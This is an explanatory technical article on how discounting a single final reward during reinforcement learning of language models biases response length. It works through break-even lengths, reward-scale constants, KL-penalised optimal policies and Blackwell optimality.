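# Length bias from discounting the final reward in reinforcement learning of language models

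## Text generation as a decision process with one reward at the end

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a large body of existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a scoring system grades it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two common forms. The score comes from a network trained to predict people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and from checking whether the answer is right in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

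The score usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. Reinforcement learning typically handles delayed rewards with a discount factor, a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 by which the algorithm multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If every token counts as a step and γ is below one, a long answer earns less than a short answer with the same positive score. The discounting bias is the resulting change in which lengths training favours. It would arise even if the score took no account of length.

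### States, actions and the end of the text

The usual formal description of such problems is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, and a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in these terms. The state at step t is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, which for Meta's Llama 3 is one of about 128,000 vocabulary entries. The transition appends the chosen token to the text. The policy is the language model, which gives the probability of each next token. A trajectory is one complete output from prompt to end, either a single response or, for an agent that uses tools, a series of turns with the tools' results in between.

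Appending a token involves no chance. The same text plus the same token always gives the same longer text, so for a single response all the randomness lies in how the policy samples. (A web search or a failing program can of course surprise an agent.)

A text episode ends when the policy produces a special end-of-sequence token, which is one entry in its vocabulary, whereas the rules determine when a board game ends. As Yang and colleagues point out, length is therefore an output of the policy, not fixed in advance. At every position the policy gives some probability to stopping, and training can raise or lower that probability as it can for any other token. A discount can change the length of answers only because the policy determines where they end.

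For example, a prompt might ask for 17 × 24. One trajectory consists of "408" and the end token. Another contains 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, followed by the end token. Both are correct, but the second is perhaps ten times as long. A weak model may need to write out these steps to be likely to get the right answer.

Each response has a maximum length. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal model in which a response that has not ended by step H is forced into a terminal state, and the grader scores it as it stands. Practice varies, and Lambert recommends scoring only responses that reach the end token and penalising the others for running too long.

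### The final reward and its two sources

A decision process has a reward at every step, but the response gets one score as a whole. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives every token but the last a reward of zero and assigns the whole score to the last one. That score is the final reward, R, which other writers call the terminal, outcome or trajectory-level reward.

One source of R is a reward model, a network that gives a response a numerical score. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another AI system has marked the better one. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

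P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is small when the network scores the preferred response well above the rejected one and large when it scores the rejected one higher.

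The best-known early example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Its labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Labelers in the training group agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the labelers predicted the choices of the rest with 69.6% accuracy. That is close to the level of human agreement, but the score still differs from a given person's judgement on many comparisons.

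The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The InstructGPT researchers used this freedom to shift the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. With discounting, the choice of zero matters, because multiplying by a factor between zero and one lowers a positive score but raises a negative one towards zero. A delayed negative score is therefore a smaller penalty than an immediate one.

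The other source of R is a verifier, a program that checks an answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. For mathematics it can compare the final answer with a known solution, and for code it can run tests. With this reward and no discounting, a policy's average return is the fraction of answers it gets right, which is how Ayoub and colleagues define accuracy. A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so discounting can reduce the value of correct answers only.

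### The return, and what the discount does to it

The return at a given step is the sum of the rewards still to come, each discounted by its delay. Writing r_t for the reward attached to token t:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

This is the same as G_t = r_t + γ·G_(t+1), which makes the single-reward case easy to work out from the end. Let the last token be number T. There the return is R. One token earlier the immediate reward is zero, so the return is γ·R. Another token earlier it is γ²·R. In general,

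G_t = γ^(T−t)·R.

(Yang and colleagues number rewards one step later and so write the exponent as T − t − 1; the difference is only one of labelling.)

At γ = 1, every token in the response has the same return, R, regardless of length. When γ is below one, the first token of an L-token response has a return of γ^(L−1)·R. Counting one more step of delay gives γ^L·R, which ranks all outputs the same way and makes the arithmetic a little simpler. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 100 tokens keeps 0.905 of its reward and one of 1,000 tokens keeps 0.368. Lambert puts the answers that reasoning models give to problems, which include long chains of intermediate steps, at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, even a γ this close to one leaves only about 0.000045 of the reward.

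### Why reinforcement learning discounts at all

Much of reinforcement learning deals with processes that have no end, such as a controller that keeps a machine running. In these processes, an undiscounted sum of rewards can diverge, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives as its reason for discounting. For example, a policy that earns one point per step forever and a policy that earns two both total infinity, so they can't be ranked by their sums. With γ = 0.99, they total 100 and 200. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that discounting has a computational benefit. When γ is below one, the update that dynamic-programming methods repeat is a contraction, meaning that each pass brings any two estimates closer together. This gives strong guarantees of convergence.

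Discounting is also sometimes used because an earlier reward is worth more. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces this use to economics and psychology, and also interprets discounting in terms of risk. If a process has probability 1 − γ of ending at each step, a reward k steps away is received with probability γ^k, so the ordinary expected total equals the discounted sum. For text, γ = 0.999 would describe a user who has a one in a thousand chance of leaving at each token.

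Researchers also discount when they do not care about speed. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues trained simulated robots to run and to stand up. Their stated goal was to maximize the undiscounted total reward, and they used γ only to make learning less noisy. An action's effect on a distant reward is hard to separate from the effects of the actions before and after it, so estimates that include distant rewards vary widely from sample to sample. Shrinking those rewards makes the estimates vary less but also biases them, because the algorithm now estimates the direction of improvement for a somewhat different goal. Schulman and colleagues note that γ below one introduces this bias however accurate the rest of the estimate is.

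When the length of a response is capped, discounting isn't needed to keep the return finite, because the response has finitely many tokens and only one reward. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) sets γ = 1 for this reason, and according to Yang and colleagues, nearly all frameworks for training language models also use γ = 1.

Ayoub and colleagues stress that long reasoning takes more computation and memory and slows the service for everyone. A developer may reasonably decide to favor shorter responses and use γ to set how strongly training does so. But γ is then part of the goal, and its value ought to be based on the computation, memory and delay that each token adds, rather than on a habit carried over from robotics.

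Reducing noise is a valid reason to discount in principle, but it seems a weak one for text. Li and colleagues found that REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, produced such noisy updates on a model of 1.3 billion parameters that it failed to improve the reward much. They reduced the noise without changing the goal by subtracting a baseline, the score of the response that the model gives when it always picks its most probable token. Discounting instead reduces noise by largely ignoring effects much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away, which is 100 tokens at γ = 0.99. When the only reward comes at the end of a text of several thousand tokens, the early tokens lose nearly all of their signal.

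### The whole response as one action

The same training can also be described without discounting, by treating the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action with a single reward. There is then no delay between action and reward, so the discount factor γ has nothing to multiply. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because each pull gives one payout and there are no later states to plan for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes its setting as a bandit environment. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the token-by-token description is unnecessary for RLHF, since the transitions are deterministic and only the finished text receives a reward.

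When γ = 1, treating each token as an action gives the same update as treating the whole response as one action. Policy-gradient methods, which include nearly all the algorithms here, change each token's log-probability in proportion to the return that follows it. If every return is R, the update for a response is R times the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. This sum equals the gradient of the response's log-probability, because the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. When γ is below one, the two updates differ, because the last token is weighted by R and the first by only γ^(L−1)·R, where L is the number of tokens in the response.

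Lambert gives this as the reason to leave discounting out of RLHF. He argues that the grade applies to the whole completion, so giving earlier tokens less weight would be arbitrary. He says discounting "may become relevant again" for agents that search the web or run code, because their turns are separate decisions with separate consequences. His argument depends on the grade capturing everything the developer wants. A developer who also wants short answers has a reason to penalize length, but discounting with γ is only one possible way to do that.

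Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call the standard practice contradictory in *From r to Q* because developers learn the reward as if the task were a bandit problem, then optimise the policy token by token. This contradiction does not affect how length is valued when γ is one, but token-level algorithms have a γ setting that users can change.

### The algorithms in brief

Raw scores make poor training signals, because a score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action or output did than a reference value. Training makes the sampled tokens more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative.

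Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually gets its reference value from a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected return at every token. This allows each token to have its own advantage. The critic is typically about as large as the language model, and Li and colleagues attribute roughly half of PPO's memory use to it. PPO also clips its updates so that one batch of samples cannot move the policy very far.

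Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In its usual form, GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, so it is close to the whole-response view.

Both algorithms often include a KL penalty, with weight β, for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used one to keep the policy near its starting point. The penalty limits how far a policy can drift towards text that a reward model overrates. PPO commonly applies it as a small deduction from the reward at each token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) does this, adds the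 score at the last token, and uses a β of 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models. The earlier rewards are then not quite zero, and a discount shrinks the later deductions along with the final reward. GRPO normally keeps the penalty outside the reward, so γ does not discount it. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now omit the penalty.

Ayoub and colleagues state that when a verifier supplies the reward, a γ below one favours, between two policies that are correct equally often, the one that reaches correct answers in fewer tokens. If γ is not close enough to one, it can also favour a policy that gives shorter responses but is correct less often.

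## Why a discounted final reward favours short sequences

Suppose a policy can respond to a prompt with either a short answer of L_S tokens that scores R_S or a long answer of L_L tokens that scores R_L, where R_L > R_S > 0. Without a discount, training favours the long answer. With a discount factor γ, the rewards become γ^(L_S)·R_S and γ^(L_L)·R_L, and the short answer's may be higher. Yang and colleagues call this an implicit preference for shorter outputs. They don't calculate its strength, though this takes only a little algebra.

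### The break-even length

The short answer wins when γ^(L_S)·R_S is greater than γ^(L_L)·R_L. Dividing both sides by γ^(L_S)·R_L gives the condition

γ^(L_L − L_S) < R_S / R_L.

Taking logarithms turns this into a condition on the extra length:

L_L − L_S > ln(R_L / R_S) / ln(1/γ).

The right-hand side is the break-even length, the most extra tokens the better answer can have before its discounted reward falls below the other answer's. For scores of 0.8 and 1.0, ln(1.0/0.8) is 0.223. Dividing by ln(1/γ) gives about 22 tokens (roughly one sentence) at γ = 0.99, 223 at 0.999 and 2,231 at 0.9999. At γ = 0.99, 22 extra tokens reduce the better answer's reward to 0.99^22 = 0.802, which is still above 0.8, and 23 reduce it to 0.794.

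The same formula gives the affordable extra length for other pairs of scores, in whole tokens:

| Short score against long score | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 against 1.0 | 5 | 51 | 512 |
| 0.8 against 1.0 | 22 | 223 | 2,231 |
| 0.5 against 1.0 | 68 | 692 | 6,931 |
| 0.1 against 1.0 | 229 | 2,301 | 23,024 |

At γ = 0.99, even an answer ten times as good can't be more than 229 tokens longer.

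The share of the reward that discounting removes when a sequence gets longer depends only on the number of added tokens, so it is the same going from 10 tokens to 32 as from 5,000 to 5,022. The break-even length depends only on the ratio of the scores, so it is the same for 0.08 against 0.10 as for 0.8 against 1.0. When γ is close to one, ln(1/γ) is nearly equal to 1 − γ. To break even, each extra token must therefore raise the score by about 1 − γ of its current value, which is 0.1% at γ = 0.999.

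A verifier scores each answer 1 or 0, never 0.8, but the formula still applies if 0.8 is the success rate of a policy whose answers all have about the same length. Ayoub and colleagues give a small example with two kinds of policy. The first finishes in two steps and succeeds with probability p, so its discounted value is p·γ. The second always succeeds but takes three steps or, with probability q, four, so its discounted value is (1 − q)·γ² + q·γ³. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the first policy has the higher value whenever γ is below about 0.93, even though it fails a tenth of the time.

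When lengths vary, a policy's expected discounted reward depends on the distribution of lengths as well as the average. Suppose two policies always answer correctly, for a reward of 1, and average 1,000 tokens. The first always writes 1,000 tokens, while the second writes 100 half the time and 1,900 the other half. At γ = 0.999, the first has an expected discounted reward of 0.368 and the second 0.527. Discounting removes 63% of the reward over the first thousand tokens and only another 23% of the original reward over the next thousand, so compared with a 1,000-token answer, the short answer gains more than the long one loses. A fixed penalty per token would give both policies the same expected reward.

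For agents, the unit of delay may be a turn instead of a token. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate phone-style apps through tool calls, and call the effect a "length tax". They point out that a turn at a given position receives less credit in a longer trajectory, whatever the task. If a turn is d turns from the end, its return is γ^d·R. Adding one more turn after it lowers the return to γ^(d+1)·R, a loss of (1 − γ)·γ^d·R.

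With γ = 0.95 per turn, a trajectory that scores 1.0 can take up to four more turns than one that scores 0.8 and still have a higher discounted reward. A turn in which the agent only looks something up, such as reading the list of alarms before changing one, delays the reward like any other turn, so it helps only if it raises the expected score by more than about 5%. The discount doesn't depend on the number of tokens in a turn, so an agent could use fewer turns by putting more into each one.

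### Stopping now or writing more

Because a policy can end its text at any position, the same comparison applies while it is still writing. Let R_now be the expected score if it stops, and R_later the expected score after k more tokens. Continuing is better when

γ^k·R_later > R_now,

or, equivalently, when k is less than ln(R_later/R_now)/ln(1/γ). This is the break-even formula again, with k as the extra length. The tokens already written have dropped out, because their discount multiplies both options equally. A plan that was worth following at the first token is therefore still worth following halfway through, unless the expected scores have changed in the meantime.

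Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of answering a mathematics problem correctly if it guesses immediately, and a 90% chance if it works through the problem first. At γ = 0.999, 400 tokens of working are just worth writing, since the expected discounted reward is 0.999^400 × 0.9, or about 0.603. If the working takes 500 tokens, the expected reward falls to about 0.546 and guessing is better. With no discount, the working would be worth writing at any length that fits under the cap.

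The gain can come from a later token. A derivation may leave the chance of a correct answer almost unchanged until its last line, so the relevant alternative to stopping is the whole derivation. The discount multiplies the value of that last line by γ once for every token before it.

Where the score does improve gradually, the discount determines where it pays to stop. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a correct answer after L tokens is 1 − e^(−L/300). This rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 100%. The length that maximizes the discounted value is the point where the chance grows by a fraction ln(1/γ) per token, which for this curve is

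L = 300·ln(1 + 1/(300·ln(1/γ))).

The length that maximizes the discounted return is about 1,061 tokens at γ = 0.9999, with 97% of answers correct. It falls to 440 tokens and 77% at γ = 0.999, and to 86 tokens and 25% at γ = 0.99. A policy that stops after 86 tokens at γ = 0.99 has therefore optimized its objective correctly, despite its lower accuracy.

### What setting γ to one removes

When γ = 1, the factor γ^L is one at every length, so two answers are compared by their scores alone. A policy's average return likewise equals its average score, so two policies with the same average score have the same value however long their answers are. In the break-even formula, ln(1/γ) shrinks to zero as γ approaches one, so the extra length that a higher score can offset grows without limit.

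This proof assumes that every response eventually ends and gets a score. If a policy could write forever, it would never be scored and would earn zero, which is better than −1 even at γ = 1. A length cap prevents this as long as the grader also scores responses that reach the cap.

Setting γ = 1 removes only the factor γ^L, so any length preference in the final reward R remains. For example, a reward model may overrate long replies, or a developer may subtract a penalty for each token from the score. With γ = 1, either effect reaches the policy undiscounted.

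An undiscounted final reward gives a model no reason to be brief. *Exercises 06*, a problem sheet on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that receives +1 for escaping from a maze and zero at all other times. Its designer trains it to maximize the undiscounted total reward and finds that it doesn't improve. The total is 1 whether the robot escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so a robot that always escapes eventually already has the maximum return. Similarly, at γ = 1, a correct answer of 100 tokens and a correct answer of 10,000 tokens earn the same return, which is a problem only if the developer cares about the extra 9,900 tokens.

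### Negative scores reverse the direction

The discussion so far has assumed positive scores, but when the score is negative, the policy gains by delaying the end. *Exercise Solutions*, a set of worked answers to textbook problems, covers an episode whose only reward is −1 at the end. The return is −γ^(T−t−1), which moves towards zero as the end moves further away. With γ = 0.99, a score of −1 is worth about −0.90 after 10 tokens and about −0.05 after 300. This suits a machine that balances a pole, because the −1 marks the pole falling and a later fall is better. For a language model, it means that padding a bad answer reduces the penalty.

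When both scores are negative, discounting favors the longer reply, and the break-even formula gives the extra length at which a worse reply overtakes a better one. At γ = 0.99, a reply that scores −1.0 beats one that scores −0.8 if it is at least 23 tokens longer. Discounting can't change a score's sign, so a reply with a positive score beats one with a negative score whatever their lengths. A score of zero stays zero.

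The verifier's reward scale can change whether discounting favours short or long answers. A developer could score correct and incorrect answers as 1 and 0, or as 1 and −1. At γ = 1 the choice doesn't affect which policy is best, because the second scale is twice the first minus one, but with discounting it can. For example, a policy might answer a hard prompt correctly only 30% of the time, whether it writes 200 tokens or 2,000. On the 1/0 scale the average score is 0.3, and at γ = 0.999 its discounted value is 0.246 for the short answers and 0.041 for the long ones, so training favours short answers. On the 1/−1 scale the average score is −0.4 and the discounted values are −0.327 and −0.054, so training favours long answers.

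With rewards of 1 and −1, the discount favours short sequences when the success rate is above 50% and long ones when it is below. The policy would therefore write more on problems that it finds hard. In this example the extra tokens only delay the reward, because the success rate is the same at both lengths, although writing more on hard problems might look sensible.

### Why an added constant matters

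Changing from one verifier scale to the other subtracts a constant, apart from a doubling that doesn't affect rankings. A developer who uses a verifier chooses the scale, but with a reward model, the preference data don't determine the constant, c, because they determine only the differences between scores. Judges compare only replies to the same prompt, so c can differ from prompt to prompt. Two reward models could fit every comparison equally well while one scores all replies to some prompt near 5 and the other scores them near −5.

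At γ = 1 this is harmless, because c raises the return of every reply to that prompt by the same amount. With a discount, the return becomes

γ^L·(R + c) = γ^L·R + γ^L·c.

The last term depends only on length. If c is positive, it is a bonus for shorter replies, and if c is negative, it is a penalty that shrinks as the reply gets longer.

With γ = 0.999, a 200-token reply that scores 0.5 has a discounted value of 0.409, and a 300-token reply that scores 0.6 has a discounted value of 0.444, so the longer, better reply ranks higher. Adding 2 to both scores changes the values to 2.047 and 1.926, and the shorter reply ranks higher. Any added constant above about 0.45 reverses the ranking. Subtracting a constant can also make the worse reply rank higher, but in favor of length. If the 200-token reply scores 0.6 and the 300-token reply scores 0.5, subtracting 2 from both gives discounted values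 of −1.146 and −1.111, so the longer, worse reply ranks higher.

The break-even length depends on the ratio of the scores, but only their differences are meaningful because the zero is a convention. In the same way, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. The InstructGPT researchers set zero at the average score of human demonstrations. If they had discounted the final reward, discounting would have pushed replies that scored above that average to be shorter and replies that scored below it to be longer. They shifted the scores by the same amount for every prompt, so if every reply to a prompt scored below zero, discounting would have favored making all of them longer.

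A developer who wants to discount a reward-model score therefore has to choose which score counts as zero as carefully as they choose γ. One safe way to add a constant is to leave it undiscounted, so that every reply receives the same amount. Similarly, Ayoub and colleagues discount the reward for correctness but add a separate formatting reward in full, so a well-formatted answer gets the same bonus at any length.

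### Constants and the wish to stop

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2024) describes a related problem in learning from people's comparisons of short segments of behaviour. The usual assumption is that a person prefers the segment with more accumulated reward. Knox and colleagues think it more likely that people judge how far each segment falls short of the best available behaviour. If so, an algorithm meant to learn rewards instead learns optimal advantages, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state.

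They prove that this mistake is harmless if the learned values are exact. The policies that were optimal under the true reward then remain optimal, whatever the discount factor. This is because the best action in any state has an advantage of zero, so the best possible total from any state onward is also zero, and discounting doesn't change it. A γ below one therefore causes no length bias in this case, but the result requires a separate and exact reward for every action, which a single score at the end of a response doesn't provide.

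Learned values are never exact, and here Knox and colleagues rely on argument and experiment instead of proof. Because the segments in a comparison have equal lengths, adding a constant to the value of every step leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the data can't determine the constant. In tasks whose length varies, however, the constant can affect whether ending is desirable. An agent will avoid ending if it can repeat a loop with a positive total, and will end as soon as it can if every loop has a negative total.

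The 2023 preprint of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tests this idea with 1,080 runs in gridworlds, which are small artificial mazes made of squares. In 75 runs, treating the learned values as rewards performed differently from taking the action with the highest learned value. The idea correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 73 of these, and in the other two both methods were close to optimal. These results strongly support the idea in a very simple setting, but they provide little evidence about how large the effect would be in a language model.

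Knox and colleagues reason about tasks without a discount, and they expect the effect to weaken as discounting increases. A short calculation supports this. A constant c at every step adds c·L to the total at γ = 1. With a discount it adds c·(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ), which can never exceed 100c at γ = 0.99. In both cases a positive constant favours long episodes. A constant that arrives only at the end adds c·γ^L, so with a discount a positive constant favours short episodes. This effect vanishes at γ = 1, where the per-step effect is strongest. Knox and colleagues' findings therefore don't establish the end-of-response effect, which rests on the algebra above, but they do show that a constant which preference data leave undetermined can control when an agent stops.

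Their paper also says that the usual methods for fine-tuning language models on preferences effectively set the discount factor γ to zero. The 2023 preprint explains that an action here is a whole reply in a conversation, and the next state includes the user's next message. Setting γ to zero therefore means that training ignores how later turns of the conversation go. If γ were zero between tokens, every token except the last would have a return of zero, and the policy would learn almost nothing. A training run can use γ = 0 between replies and γ = 1 within each reply without contradiction.

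### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

So far the better of two values has simply won. When training includes a KL penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over many responses, and the bias changes the proportions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the standard result for an undiscounted reward r, where x is the prompt, y is the response and π_ref is the reference model:

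π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Training multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. The smaller β is, the more sharply this factor grows. Dividing by Z(x) then makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one.

The result doesn't depend on where r comes from, so γ^L·R can take its place, provided that the penalty itself has no discount. Ayoub and colleagues use an objective of this form, in which L counts only the reasoning tokens. To see why the substitution works, write the objective as the average of γ^L·R − β·ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. Collecting the terms turns it into

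β·ln Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(γ^L·R/β) / Z(x).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique best policy. If PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token and discounts the penalty too, this formula no longer holds exactly.

The bias is visible in the ratio between two responses. Training multiplies the reference odds of the short response against the long one by

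exp((γ^(L_S)·R_S − γ^(L_L)·R_L)/β).

For two correct answers with R = 1 and no discount, the exponent is zero, so training leaves their relative probability as it was in the reference model. With γ = 0.999 and lengths of 100 and 1,000 tokens, the discounted rewards are 0.905 and 0.368. Training then multiplies the ratio of the short answer's probability to the long one's by 2.9 at β = 0.5 and by about 46,000 at β = 0.05. The KL penalty thus controls how far the bias shifts the policy, but it doesn't change the break-even length, because the sign of the exponent depends only on the discounted rewards.

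Besides removing the reward for length, the discount removes most of the pressure for long answers to be correct, which a comparison between correct answers doesn't show. In the formula, a wrong answer with R = 0 has a factor of exp(0) = 1 at every length, while a correct one has exp(γ^L/β). At β = 0.05 and γ = 1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by about 485 million. At γ = 0.999 and 5,000 tokens, it multiplies them by only 1.14. A policy that still writes 5,000 tokens on a hard problem therefore gets little signal about which attempts are correct.

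When R is negative, the factor exp(γ^L·R/β) is less than one but rises towards one as the response gets longer, so long responses are penalized less. Adding a constant c to the reward has no effect when γ = 1, because it multiplies every response's weight by exp(c/β), which Z(x) absorbs. With a discount, the added factor is exp(γ^L·c/β), which depends on length and so doesn't cancel.

All of this assumes a fixed reference model. Ayoub and colleagues replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, because a discounted policy that changes too quickly can collapse, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. Smaller steps may well prevent this, but they don't limit how far the policy eventually moves from the original reference. If each stage reached its optimum and became the next reference, the factor after n stages would be exp(n·γ^L·R/β), the same as for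 a single stage with β divided by n. In the example with β = 0.5, ten stages would raise the factor from 2.9 to 46,000, the same as a single stage with β = 0.05.

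## How close to one the discount must be to keep accuracy

Yang and colleagues regard a γ below one as a largely unexplored way to control length. Ayoub and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for using it. They prove that if a verifier scores answers 1 or 0 and γ is close enough to one, the best policy gives up no accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest correct answers on average. The practical value of this result depends on how close to one γ has to be.

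### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted return at every γ between some threshold and one. David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962. This is stricter than being optimal at γ = 1, because even a slight discount usually breaks ties between policies. Ayoub and colleagues apply the definition within a class of policies, such as those that a particular network can represent, so a Blackwell optimal policy may still be wrong most of the time if the class is weak.

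The full version of the small example from the previous section has three policies. The two-step policy is right 90% of the time. The other two are always right, but one needs a fourth step 20% of the time and the other needs it 50% of the time.

| Policy | Mean steps | Return at γ = 1 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct, fourth step 20% of the time | 3.2 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.794 |
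| Always correct, fourth step 50% of the time | 3.5 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.770 |
| Correct 90% of the time | 2 | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.810 |

Without a discount, the two policies that always succeed are tied. Any discount γ between zero and one favours the one that averages 3.2 steps, by (0.5 − 0.2)·γ²·(1 − γ). The two-step policy overtakes it when 0.9γ is greater than 0.8γ² + 0.2γ³, which happens when γ is below √8.5 − 2, or about 0.915. The best policy under the discount is then wrong a tenth of the time. At higher values of γ, the discount only breaks the tie between the two policies that always succeed.

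### The expansion around γ = 1

Let p be a policy's success rate and L the mean length of its correct responses. Wrong responses earn nothing, so the discounted return J is p times the average of γ^(length − 1) over the correct ones. When γ is close to one, each of these powers is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)(length − 1), which gives

J ≈ p·(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

Ayoub and colleagues show that the approximation's error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the cap on length. The approximation is good only if the length times (1 − γ) is well below one. For a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, it gives 0.99001 at γ = 0.99999, where the true value is 0.99006, but 0.001 at γ = 0.999, where the true value is 0.368. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the error bound at γ = 0.999 is about 2.1, which is more than the largest possible return.

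### Accuracy first, then length

The theorem follows from comparing two policies with this expansion. Suppose that π* is Blackwell optimal, with success rate p* and mean successful length L*, and that π is any other policy in the class, with p and L. The difference between their returns is

(p* − p) − (1 − γ)·(p*(L* − 1) − p(L − 1)) + an error of order (1 − γ)².

As γ approaches one, the last two terms go to zero and the first stays the same. If π had a higher success rate than π*, the difference would become negative, and π* would not be optimal for γ near one. So π* must have the highest success rate in the class.

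If π shares this success rate, the first term is zero and the second is −(1 − γ)·p*·(L* − L), which shrinks more slowly than the error as γ approaches one. If π's correct answers were shorter on average (L < L*), this term would make the difference negative for γ near one, which is again a contradiction. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore maximizes accuracy and, among the most accurate policies, minimizes the mean length of correct answers. Ayoub and colleagues call this a shortest-path policy.

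Not every shortest-path policy is Blackwell optimal. The previous section compared two policies that always answer correctly and average 1,000 tokens. They have the same accuracy and the same L, but the one whose lengths vary has the higher return at every γ below one, so only it can be Blackwell optimal. In the main text of their preprint, Ayoub and colleagues describe the sets of shortest-path and Blackwell-optimal policies as equal, but the published theorem correctly states only that every Blackwell-optimal policy is a shortest-path policy.

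L leaves out wrong answers. A policy could write to the cap on every problem that it fails and still be a shortest-path policy.

### The threshold at the scale of tokens

In the three-policy example, a γ of 0.92 is enough because the paths differ by about one step. Language models need much higher values. Suppose that one policy is right 80% of the time with answers of 1,000 tokens, and another is right 78% of the time with answers of 400. Setting the two expansions equal gives

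1 − γ = (0.80 − 0.78) / (0.80 × 999 − 0.78 × 399) ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁵.

If every answer has exactly the stated length, the break-even formula from the previous section gives a slightly more accurate value of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ for 1 − γ. The more accurate policy therefore has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.999958. At γ = 0.9999, its return is 0.724, compared with 0.749 for the policy that is right 78% of the time.

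The largest 1 − γ that keeps accuracy is roughly proportional to the gap in accuracy. With success rates of 80% and 79.9% at the same two lengths, 1 − γ has to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. How close γ must be to one therefore depends on the task, and 0.999 is far too low for either of these pairs.

### The critical discount factor

A finite class of policies always has a threshold. With a length cap, the difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ of degree at most H − 1, so it has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. A finite class has finitely many pairs of policies, so there is a largest root below one. Between that root and one, the ranking of policies does not change, so the same policies are optimal at every γ.

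In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted objective is also Blackwell optimal. They warn against confusing it with the point from which one particular policy stays optimal. In one of their examples, a policy is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards, but the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75 because a worse policy ties with it there, and an algorithm run at 0.75 could return the worse policy.

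Ayoub and colleagues treat each prompt as a separate problem with its own Blackwell discount factor, and define the critical discount factor as the largest of these over a finite set of prompts. Adding a prompt can raise the critical factor but never lower it. A single prompt can determine it if a much shorter method works almost as well as the best one on that prompt. With infinitely many prompts, the Blackwell discount factors could approach one, and then no γ below one would preserve accuracy on every prompt.

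The threshold also depends on the class of policies, and a larger class can raise or lower it. Adding a policy that is right 79.9% of the time in 400 tokens to the example above moves the threshold closer to one. If the class also gains a policy that is right 85% of the time in 300 tokens, that policy has the highest expected discounted reward at every γ, so discounting no longer reduces accuracy. A threshold measured for one model may therefore be wrong for a stronger model, or for the same model later in training.

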